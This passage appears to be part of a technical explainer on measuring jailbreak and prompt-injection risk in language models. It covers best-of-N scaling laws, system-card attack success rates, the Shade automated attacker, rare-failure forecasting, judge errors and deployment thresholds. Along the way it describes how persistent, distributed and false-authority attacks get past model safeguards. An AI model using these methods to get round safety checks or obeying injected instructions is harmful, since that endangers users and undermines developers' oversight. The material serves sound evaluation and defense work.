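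Neither model is safer in every respect. An attacker needs 100 attempts on average to get a request past Model A, but any request will eventually succeed. Model B always fails on the same 1% of requests, so anyone who sends one of them succeeds on the first try. Those failures are easier to fix than Model A's, because they recur whenever a tester resends the prompt.

### From one attempt to many

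In 2024, John Hughes and colleagues introduced best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that randomly alters a harmful request again and again until one version works. The success rate rose sharply with the number of attempts, even when the alterations were as simple as changed letters. The rise followed a fairly regular curve, but its steepness differed between attacks and models, and nobody could predict it.

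*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives such a curve from two assumptions. The first is that attempts at the same request succeed independently, each with probability p. This p is the prompt risk if the attacker resends one fixed prompt, or the average prompt risk over the possible versions if the attacker draws a new one each time. The chance that all N attempts at one request fail is then (1 − p)^N.

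The second assumption is that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two parameters set its shape:

f(p) = p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

The constant B(α, β) makes the total probability equal 1. It is the integral of the numerator from 0 to 1, which equals Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α+β). The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The average risk is α/(α+β). When α is below 1, many requests have a risk close to zero.

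The share of requests that survive N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying f(p) by (1 − p)^N only raises the exponent of (1 − p), so the integral has the same form as before, with β + N in place of β:

share surviving = B(α, β+N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)]

For large N, adding α to the argument of Γ multiplies its value by about N^α. The last fraction is therefore about N^(−α), which gives the scaling law:

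ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

If α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average risk is 0.4/4.4, so about 9% of single attempts succeed. The constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69. At 100 attempts, N^(−0.4) is 0.158, so ASR@100 is about 1 − 1.69 × 0.158, or 73% (the exact formula gives 74%). ASR@1,000 is about 89%. The approximation doesn't work for a single attempt, because it gives a negative number. For small N, Feng and colleagues replace N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which gives 41% at ten attempts, the same as the exact formula.

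The curve flattens because the easiest requests succeed first. Among requests that have failed j times, the average chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α+β+j). In this example, it falls from 9% at the start to 0.4% after 100 failures. About a quarter of requests still haven't succeeded after 100 attempts, whereas practically none would remain if every request had a 9% chance of succeeding on each attempt. Reducing the remaining share to a tenth of its value takes about 316 times as many attempts.

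The same formula fills in the range between Models A and B. All four rows below have an average risk of 1%.

| How the risk falls on requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% risk (Model A) | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Beta, α = 1, β = 99 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Beta, α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 7% | 22% | 37% |
| 1% of requests always succeed (Model B) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

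At a given average, a larger α means that the chance of success rises faster with repeated attempts. One passage in the paper says that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but the paper's formulas imply the opposite. The first three rows differ by less than three points at ten attempts and by more than 60 at 1,000. A test with few attempts can therefore miss large differences in how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

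### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To use the law, a tester makes a modest number of attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that best fit the counts. Feng and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that treats each request's observed success rate as its true risk. The simpler method wrongly assumes that requests with no observed successes have no risk. A request with a 1 in 500 chance of success per attempt has an 82% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but an 86% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

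The version of their estimator that usually did best starts from the measured ASR@n and uses the fitted α only to extend it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If 74% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.26 × 0.4, or about 90%.

The experiment used 159 harmful requests, three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two automated judges, giving 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. With 100 attempts per request, the forecasts of ASR@1000 missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. Half of the combinations were easy to forecast because more than 97% of requests had succeeded by 1,000 attempts. In the other half, the forecasts missed by about 2.5 points on average, compared with about 17.3 for the simpler method, so the advantage doesn't depend on the easy cases.

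The forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, so they usually understated the risk. The largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the measured rate was 88.6%. A developer whose forecast falls near a deployment threshold should leave some margin for underestimation.

Using fewer requests also increased the forecasts' average error, from 1.7 points with 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. Spreading the attempts unevenly over the requests made the forecasts worse too.

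The study tested the forecasts only up to 1,000 attempts, and extrapolating much further is riskier. Under a Beta distribution, every request eventually succeeds, so if a model is immune to some requests, the forecast will be too high at very large numbers of attempts. The fitted parameters apply only to one combination of requests, attack, target and judge, so changing any of these requires a new fit.

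The judge's false alarms also add up over many attempts, and the formula counts them as real successes. With the attack that randomly changes letters, 97.6% of requests to Llama succeeded within 1,000 attempts according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. People should therefore check a sample of the requests that succeeded only once in hundreds of attempts, because false alarms are most likely to have decided those results.

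### When one attack overtakes another

One attack might always work on 20% of requests and never on the rest, while another works 5% of the time on every request. The first looks four times as strong on a single attempt. By the fifth attempt, the second has succeeded on 23% of requests, and it stays ahead from then on.

Feng and colleagues found such a reversal on GPT-4.1 mini. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write strings to add to harmful requests, beat random letter changes on the first attempt. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. A developer who used single attempts to choose which attack to test for longer would have dropped the one that eventually succeeded on more requests. *Fair ASR* reports a similar reversal between five and 100 calls in its comparison of a tree search with random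 alterations.

A tester can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Against Llama, the random changes needed 484 attempts per request to succeed on 95% of requests, and a forecast from 200 attempts gave 466. For another attack on the same model, the forecast was 382 but the true number was 320, an overestimate that makes the model look safer than it is.

### Results by number of attempts in system cards

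Some developers now publish attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. Anthropic reports them for prompt injection in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The security firm Gray Swan ran public competitions to collect attacks and selected 1,804 that worked across many models. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent might leak private data, destroy files or send money.

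| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Fable 5.1's figures are based on five successful attacks in about 7,100 runs. With so few successes, its true attack success rate could plausibly be a third of the measured rate or more than twice as high. The average also hides a weakness when the agent operates a computer through its graphical interface, where attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding.

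It is hard to tell from fifteen attempts how unevenly the risk is spread, because when nearly every risk is far below 1 in 15, the success rate grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, whatever the spread. A longer series is available for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections succeeded against it 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the risk had been 4.7% for every attack and scenario, the rates would have been 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The actual rate is close to this for ten attempts but far lower for 100, so some attacks or scenarios must have been much harder than others. A Beta distribution fitted to the rates for one and 100 attempts would give about 28% for ten, so the scaling law describes these results only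 roughly.

Anthropic also reports a test with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer models, with 200 attempts per scenario. The card gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The "probes" are an extra safeguard that inspects outside material before the model acts on it.

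| Model, with thinking | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The risk clearly varied between scenarios. If every scenario had carried Fable 5.1's average risk of 9.26% per attempt, the chance that a given scenario would survive 200 attempts would be less than 1 in 100 million, but nine of the 40 did.

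The choice of measure changes the comparison between models. By successful attempts, Fable 5.1 looks more than three times as vulnerable as Opus 5, but an attacker with 200 attempts would have broken 31 scenarios on Fable 5.1 and 27 on Opus 5. The choice also changes how useful the probes look, since they cut Fable 5.1's successful attempts by 78% but its broken scenarios by only 42%. The reduction in successful attempts is more relevant to a company worried about stray attacks, and the reduction in broken scenarios to one that expects a persistent attacker.

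The differences between rows are less informative about the models themselves. A classifier for cybersecurity requests passed most of Fable 5.1's coding work to an older model, Opus 4.8, which gave 95% of the valid responses. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The test therefore measures the product users get, including its fallback. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later upgrade to that product.

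Earlier models were also vulnerable in graphical interfaces. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, an attack in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time at least once in 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

### One failure in N, or N successes in a row

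Programming tests often report pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N tries. It is calculated the same way as ASR@N, but a high value is desirable here because it means the model can solve more problems for a user who can check each answer and try again.

A user who can't check the answers needs the model to be right every time. If a model answers question i correctly with probability qᵢ, the share of questions it gets right on all N independent tries is the average of qᵢ^N, which falls as N grows. Refusal tests should apply the same standard, because a model withstands N attempts at a request only if it responds safely to all of them. The share of requests it withstands is 1 − ASR@N.

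Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% correctly on all of five tries. If the same 3% of questions had failed every time, the second score would also have been 97%. If every question had an independent 3% chance of failing on each try, the second score would be 0.97^5, or about 86%. The model therefore failed at least once on about 14% of the questions, several times the 3% that failed on a single try.

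If the tester also rewords the questions between tries, some of the drop may come from the new wording rather than repetition, since a reworded question can be harder than the original. A developer needs separate follow-up tests for the two causes, one that repeats the same prompt and one that changes its wording.

### When attempts are not independent

The formulas assume that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker and doesn't affect the next attempt. In real use, a failed attempt may alert the developer. Anthropic calls its Shade test deliberately permissive, partly because repeated attempts increase the chance of detection.

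Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to an account ban with probability d. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

p / [p + (1 − p) × d]

With p = 1% and d = 5%, this is about 17%, although unlimited attempts would make success almost certain. For a request with a risk of 1 in 10,000, it is only 0.2%. Bans therefore help most with requests that need many attempts, and hardly at all with those that succeed on the first. Their effectiveness also depends on how easily the attacker can open new accounts, since ten accounts would raise the 17% to 84%. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer faces no bans, so a developer releasing one should assume that attackers can make as many attempts as they can pay for.

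Attempts can also come from many places at once. An attacker can send the same email with a hidden instruction to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail. If the instruction works on one reading in 1,000, and the readings are independent, the chance that at least one agent obeys is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

No single account behaves suspiciously, so a limit on attempts per user wouldn't stop this. The developer would have to notice the same text turning up in many inboxes.

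Repeated attempts can add less risk than the formula suggests. At temperature 0, for example, resending a prompt usually produces nearly the same reply. Resending one prompt is also a poor way to use a large budget if the risk depends on the wording. Suppose 1 in 100 wordings of a request always works and the others never do. An attacker who sends one random wording 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while one who tries 100 random wordings once each has a 63% chance. Reports of ASR@100 should therefore state whether the attempts used new prompts or only new replies to the same prompt.

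Attackers who learn from each reply do better than the formula predicts, because their chance of success rises as they go. A curve fitted to random alterations describes a persistent attacker with no skill, and an adaptive search may need far fewer attempts. Success also depends on how the attacker was trained. Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and Anthropic describes the resulting success rates as high. A developer that switches to a better attacker has to measure the success rate at each number of attempts again, because the old curve no longer applies.

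## Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A test of a few thousand prompts often produces no failures, but a popular model may answer billions of messages a day. The developer has to work out how high the failure rate could still be, and whether the test reveals anything about failures too rare to appear in it.

### When a test finds no failures

As in a replay of old conversations, a failure with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never appearing in n independent trials. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

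(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications.

After 1,000 independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million takes 3 million trials with no failures. Measuring a rare failure rate takes more trials than bounding it. According to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tester needs about 10 million ordinary samples to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10%. Bounding the rate at that level takes 300,000 trials with no failures.

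The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 0.3%, at least 95% of 1,000-trial tests would show a failure. This doesn't hold for the reported results if a developer runs many tests and reports only those with no failures. If 20 models all have a failure rate of 0.3%, about one of them will show no failures in 1,000 trials.

The bound also covers only the settings tested. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to one prompt at two temperatures and found no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

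Repeated answers to a few requests aren't independent trials of the whole range of requests. Suppose 1% of requests always fail and the rest never do. Sending 1,000 different requests once each will almost certainly reveal a failure, but sending 50 requests 20 times each has about a 60% chance of revealing none, because it gives only 50 chances to draw a bad request. For failures like these, if the 50-request test reveals none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/50, or 6%.

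### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Recording only passes and failures throws away useful information. A prompt with a risk of 1 in 200 and one with a risk of 1 in a billion will usually both pass, but the 1 in 200 is a warning that other prompts may be worse. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the risk of each test prompt and use the highest values to forecast what a much larger set of prompts would contain. They forecast three quantities for n prompts:

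- Worst-query risk is the highest prompt risk among the n prompts.
- Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose risk exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one unsafe answer when the model answers each prompt once, or 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

These three measures can differ widely. If each of 10,000 prompts has a risk of 1 in 10,000, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and the behavior frequency at the 50% level is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

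To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each prompt risk into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

A risk of 1 in 10,000 has a score of −2.2, a risk of 1% has a score of −1.5, and a risk of 50% has a score of 0.4. The researchers take the ten highest scores in the test and note what share of the test prompts scored at least that high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, this share is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth. They then fit a straight line to the ten points by least squares:

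ln(share of prompts scoring at least this high) = a × score + b

The score that only one prompt in n reaches is therefore

score(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Since a is negative, this score rises with n. The formula p = exp(−exp(−score)) turns it back into a risk.

Suppose the line for a test of 1,000 prompts has a = −5.76 and b = −15.5. The score then rises by 0.4 with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

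| Prompts drawn | Forecast score of the riskiest | Its prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.9 | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.1 | 5% |
| 100,000 | −0.7 | 13% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many draws. Under fairly general conditions, the largest draw approximately follows one of three families of distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of draws above a high score s is about e^(−(s − μ)/β), where μ and β are constants, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line as s rises. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel case by analogy with training. Picking the riskiest prompt from a larger and larger set is a kind of optimization, and a model's error falls along a similar curve as training continues. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but the evidence for it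 has to come from the accuracy of the forecasts.

The researchers tested the method on prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. When the researchers forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Worst-query forecasts were that close 72% of the time across all test sizes. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so this one tends to overestimate the risk.

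Some of the misses were very large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute errors were below two percentage points because most of the risks were tiny.

The risks were tiny partly because the main experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. A tester can calculate this probability without sampling, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt and looked for a key term anywhere in them. Forecasts of worst-query risk for up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no test prompt had a risk above 50% but a prompt in the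 larger set did, the method forecast this 75% of the time.

The line depends on only ten scores, so an unlucky test set can change its slope. The experiments also stopped at about 100,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for much larger deployments, but a forecast for a billion prompts would extend it four orders of magnitude beyond the tested range.

### Sampling from a less safe model

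Forecasts like these require an estimate of each prompt's risk, and a few answers per prompt can give a very misleading one. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, without any jailbreak. They compared a single answer to each request with up to 10,000 answers:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Within 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
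| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is ASR@10,000. Repetition accounts for only part of the increase, because the researchers generated the single answers at temperature 0 and the repeated ones at temperature 1. The number of answers also affected which model looked safer. Llama 3.1 8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but on more after about 1,000 answers per request.

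The judge's false alarms add up over 10,000 answers. But if the judge makes mistakes equally often on Olmo's and Llama 3.1 8B's answers, the Olmo result implies that false alarms account for at most 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is too expensive for routine use, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard way of estimating rare events. The tester samples from a distribution in which the event is common, then corrects for having done so. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used it to find how often randomly drawn prompts make a model produce one particular token. Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and sample answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model. They estimate the original model's prompt risk as

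estimated risk = (1/k) × the sum of B(oᵢ) × P(oᵢ) / Q(oᵢ) over k answers

B(o) is 1 if the judge labels answer o harmful and 0 if not. P(o) is the probability that the original model writes exactly that answer to the prompt, and Q(o) is the probability that the less safe version does. The answer's weight is P(o)/Q(o).

Suppose the less safe version writes 500 answers and 100 of them are harmful. The original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those 100, so each has a weight of 0.0005. The estimated risk is

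(100 × 0.0005) / 500 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the tester would have had a 95% chance of seeing no failure at all.

In practice, the weights are uneven. If one of the 100 harmful answers had a weight of 0.05 instead, that answer alone would double the estimate. The weights become more uneven as the less safe version moves away from the original, so a version that is harmful all the time can give worse estimates than a milder one. The less safe version must also be able to write every harmful answer that the original can, because the estimate leaves out any kind it never writes.

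The method matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate risks of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, even the 10,000 direct samples used for comparison have a 37% chance of containing no failure, and the researchers excluded prompts with no observed failures from the comparison.

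An independent test had less encouraging results. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 answers per run. In three categories of harmful request, the average of five runs missed the reference value by 31%, 44% and 129%. Direct sampling with the same number of answers would typically have missed by only 7 to 28%, because the true risks were fairly high (0.25% to 3.8%). But the errors may reflect a poor choice of the less safe version more than a flaw in the method, because that version was hardly less safe than the original model. In one category, 2.3% of its answers were harmful, compared with 2.6% for the original.

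Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. It pauses partway through a batch of answers, copies those that seem headed for failure, drops some of the others, and reweights the remaining answers to compensate. Its errors in the same three categories were 14 to 26%, which is no clear improvement on direct sampling at these risks. It has a clearer advantage if the developer later broadens the definition of failure. In an experiment with a small story-writing model, its samples remained usable under a broader definition, while reusing Angell and colleagues' samples underestimated the failure rate by up to 58% because the less safe version had been targeted at the old definition.

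Nazeri and colleagues object that estimates of this kind come with no guarantee. They search for harmful answers and add up the original model's probability of writing each one. No matter how they search, the total can't exceed the true risk as the judge defines it, so it is a guaranteed lower limit. A developer can use that limit to show that a model is too risky, but not that it is safe enough.

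### Estimating risk without the weights

Angell and colleagues need the model's weights to build the less safe version. A developer has the weights, but outside testers usually don't unless the model is open. Liu and colleagues' alternative also reads the model's internal activity.

Some methods need only prompts and answers. Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to the prompts instead of the answers. They generated math problems by filling blanks in templates, so they knew how likely each problem was. Failures clustered on a few values. In one template, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. They drew such problems more often and reweighted the results, which gave the same precision with up to 156 times fewer runs. The method is harder to apply to real traffic because nobody knows the exact probability of each prompt there.

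Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, reach rare failures in stages. They wanted to know how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes more than 6,000 tokens in response to prompts drawn from an artificial distribution. Of the first 1,000 prompts, 10% led to at least 492 tokens. The researchers varied those prompts, keeping only variations that also passed 492 tokens, and 10% of the new set passed 1,022. Of the next set, 10% passed 2,243, and of the last, 23% passed 6,000. The estimate is the product of these shares:

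0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23 = 0.00023

This took 3,700 calls to the model. Ordinary sampling would have found about one failure, on average, in the same number of calls. The method works in stages because length varies by degree. It would be harder to use for dangerous requests, where most answers are flat refusals and none is visibly closer to a failure than another.

### Judge errors when failures are rare

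All of these methods estimate how often the judge reports a failure, so false alarms distort the results most when failures are rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) faced this problem at Pinterest, where a language model checks samples of what users see (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). If 0.1% of items break a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged items are false alarms.

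A tester who knows the judge's catch rate (TPR) and false-alarm rate (FPR) can correct for its errors by rearranging Chouldechova and colleagues' formula:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the measured rate is 0.2%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 0.1%, the true rate is 0.11%. If the FPR is really 0.15%, the true rate is only 0.06%. The corrected figure therefore needs a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides one. But such a small FPR is also hard to measure, because false alarms are rare. By the rule of three, showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000 acceptable replies without a false alarm. It is usually easier to have people read every flagged reply, which would mean reading 2,000 in a test of a million replies with a measured rate of 0.2%.

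Reading the flagged replies doesn't reveal the failures the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns in agents that handle transactions. If a judge catches 20% of failures and flags nothing in 1,000 replies, the upper bound on the true failure rate is 1.5%, compared with 0.3% for a judge that catches every failure. If the developer doesn't know what share the judge catches, a count of zero gives no bound, which is another reason for people to check some of the replies that passed.

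Importance sampling makes each false alarm distort the estimate more. The original model writes refusals more often than the less safe version, so a refusal usually has a weight above 1. In the example with 500 answers, mistaking one such refusal for a harmful answer would add at least 1/500, or 0.2%, to an estimate that should be 0.01%. A person should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights before anyone uses the estimate.

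### More draws from the same distribution

A forecast from test prompts to future prompts assumes that both come from the same perturbation distribution. Jones and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and consider only attackers who don't adapt. Angell and colleagues' estimate for a single prompt doesn't need it, but their forecast for unseen prompts does. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that n new prompts include one above τ is

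1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The researchers tested the method on the 7,725 Grok-3 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests, using 30% of the paraphrases to forecast the risks of the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate. But if the researchers split the paraphrases at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request appeared in both parts. In that case, the result shows that the method can forecast the risks of new wordings of requests already in the sample, which is easier than forecasting the risks of new requests.

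A model's estimated failure rate can depend heavily on the prompt distribution. Eshra and colleagues estimated how often one of Nvidia's Nemotron models writes at least 20,000 tokens under two artificial prompt distributions, and got 54.5% for one and 0.9% for the other. Both estimates can be correct because each is a rate for a different distribution.

An adaptive attacker deliberately changes the distribution of prompts. Suppose two models behave identically on every paraphrase of a harmful request, but when a user invents a special authorization, the first refuses and the second always complies. If a developer estimates the risk of 1,000 paraphrases and forecasts that the riskiest of 100,000 would have a risk of 0.1%, the forecast will be the same for both models, even though an attacker who thinks of the authorization trick will succeed every time against the second. Testing more paraphrases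 or fitting a better curve wouldn't reveal the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro behaved much like the second model in FAR.AI's test of false authority. Even an attacker who uses only paraphrases may find a risky wording sooner than the forecast suggests, because the forecast assumes random draws.

To forecast failures in ordinary use, a developer can draw the test prompts from replayed traffic, and the forecast should hold as long as users keep asking similar things. For an adaptive attacker, the developer can count each complete attack run as one trial. If 200 independent runs of an automated attacker against randomly drawn requests all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another run succeeds is about 1.5%. That bound applies only to the same attacker with the same number of queries per run.

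## Setting the threshold and choosing which distribution governs it

A developer that has measured or forecast a failure rate still has to decide whether it is low enough. A rate of 0.1% may be fine when the failure is misspelling a name, but far too high when it is giving instructions that could kill thousands of people. A model's failure rate also differs between perturbation distributions, so the developer has to choose which distribution governs the deployment threshold. It could apply the threshold to the rate expected in real traffic, the worst rate in any user group or perturbation family, the effort an adaptive attacker needs, or one score that combines several tests.

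### From tolerated harm to a tolerated rate

Expected frequency has the advantage of a direct link to harm. If people use a model N times a year, a share p of those uses fail, and each failure does harm h on average, the expected harm is N × p × h. A developer that tolerates a total harm of H per year can therefore tolerate a failure rate of

p = H / (N × h)

Suppose a model answers 1 billion questions a year that call for a source, and each invented source wastes about $2 worth of someone's time. If the developer tolerates $1 million of such losses a year, the tolerated rate is

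1,000,000 / (1,000,000,000 × 2) = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000. The measured rate has to be well below this to leave room for chance. With 5 failures in 22,000 replies, the measured rate is 0.023%, less than half the limit, but the 95% upper bound is 0.048%, which only just passes.

N should count only the uses in which the failure could occur, and the developer has to measure p on the same uses. Dividing the number of bad medical answers by all the model's traffic makes the rate look smaller without preventing any harm. The formula also doesn't specify who chooses H, and a developer that sets it alone is deciding what losses other people should bear.

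The main objection is that this approach doesn't work for rare catastrophes. Suppose users ask for help with a weapon 100,000 times a year, and each full answer does $10 million of damage on average, because one in 1,000 leads to an attack costing $10 billion. With the same $1 million limit, the tolerated rate is 1 in a million. By the rule of three, showing that the model meets this rate takes 3 million independent trials without a failure, which is equal to 30 years of such requests. A shared jailbreak could also change the rate long before 30 years had passed.

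### The average against the worst family

If family i has a failure rate fᵢ and makes up a share wᵢ of traffic, the two simplest ways to combine the families are

expected rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

worst-family rate = the largest of f₁, f₂, …, fₖ

They can rank two models in opposite orders:

| | Share of traffic | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and paraphrases | 90% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
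| Translations | 9% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Personas | 1% | 6% | 1% |
| Expected rate | | 0.28% | 0.51% |
| Worst-family rate | | 6% | 1% |

Model C is better by the weighted sum because few users write persona prompts. In general, suppose one model is worse by a gap g in a family with traffic share w, and better by an average of e over the rest of the traffic. The weighted sum still favors that model as long as

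w < e / (e + g)

Here g is 5 points and e is about 0.29, so Model C keeps its lead until personas reach about 5.5% of traffic. A developer unsure of its traffic shares can calculate this break-even point and consider whether the real share could plausibly be on the other side of it.

The average and the highest attack success rate also rank the models differently in the tests of Qwen3 4B by Ehghaghi and colleagues. The attacks were gradient-based search, model-guided refinement and a set of fixed templates. With the three weighted equally, the average success rate was 73% for the original model and 75% for the version with extra safety training. The highest of the three rates was 98% for the original and 83% for the safety-trained version. An attacker who can use all three methods will choose the best one, so the equal weights in the average don't describe any real population.

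For user groups, the choice between the two formulas depends on whether the developer limits harm in total or per person. A limit on total harm leads to the weighted sum, in which a small improvement for a large group can make up for serious failures in a small one. Now suppose the developer tolerates harm c per person per year, and each person uses the model u times. A group of n people then has a tolerated harm of c × n and makes u × n uses, so its tolerated failure rate is

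(c × n) / (u × n × h) = c / (u × h)

Group size cancels out, so every group gets the same limit. The model passes only if the worst-served group is below that limit, which is the maximum rule. The best argument for the rule is that speakers of Albanian have as much claim to a safe product as speakers of French, and a per-person limit doesn't let a developer discount them for being fewer. If failures do more harm in one group, such as people in a mental health crisis, h is larger and that group's limit is stricter.

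The maximum is harder to defend across perturbation families, because testers decide where one family ends and the next begins. Suppose personas are the worst family, and the model fails on 4% of them. If the tester splits them into equal numbers of claimed jobs, on which the model fails 1% of the time, and fictional framings, on which it fails 7% of the time, the worst-family rate rises to 7% even though the model hasn't changed. The weighted sum stays the same. A developer that uses the maximum should therefore fix the list of families before testing.

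The worst-family rate is still an average within one family, so it also isn't the worst-case risk. A developer worried about an attacker would be wrong to treat a low worst-family rate as protection.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

Attackers choose their prompts, so developers can learn little about attackers from traffic shares. It is more useful to measure the resources an attack requires. Security engineers have long rated locks and ciphers this way, and researchers have now tried it on language models, measuring computation, money and time.

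Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of any model that helps write the prompts. They plot the share of requests that have succeeded against the average computation spent, and find the average at which half have succeeded. Templates reached that point after 21.2 trillion operations on the original Qwen3 4B and 24.5 trillion on the safety-trained version, while refinement took 31.3 trillion and 44.8 trillion. Gradient-based search never reached 50% on the original but reached it on the safety-trained version after 189 trillion.

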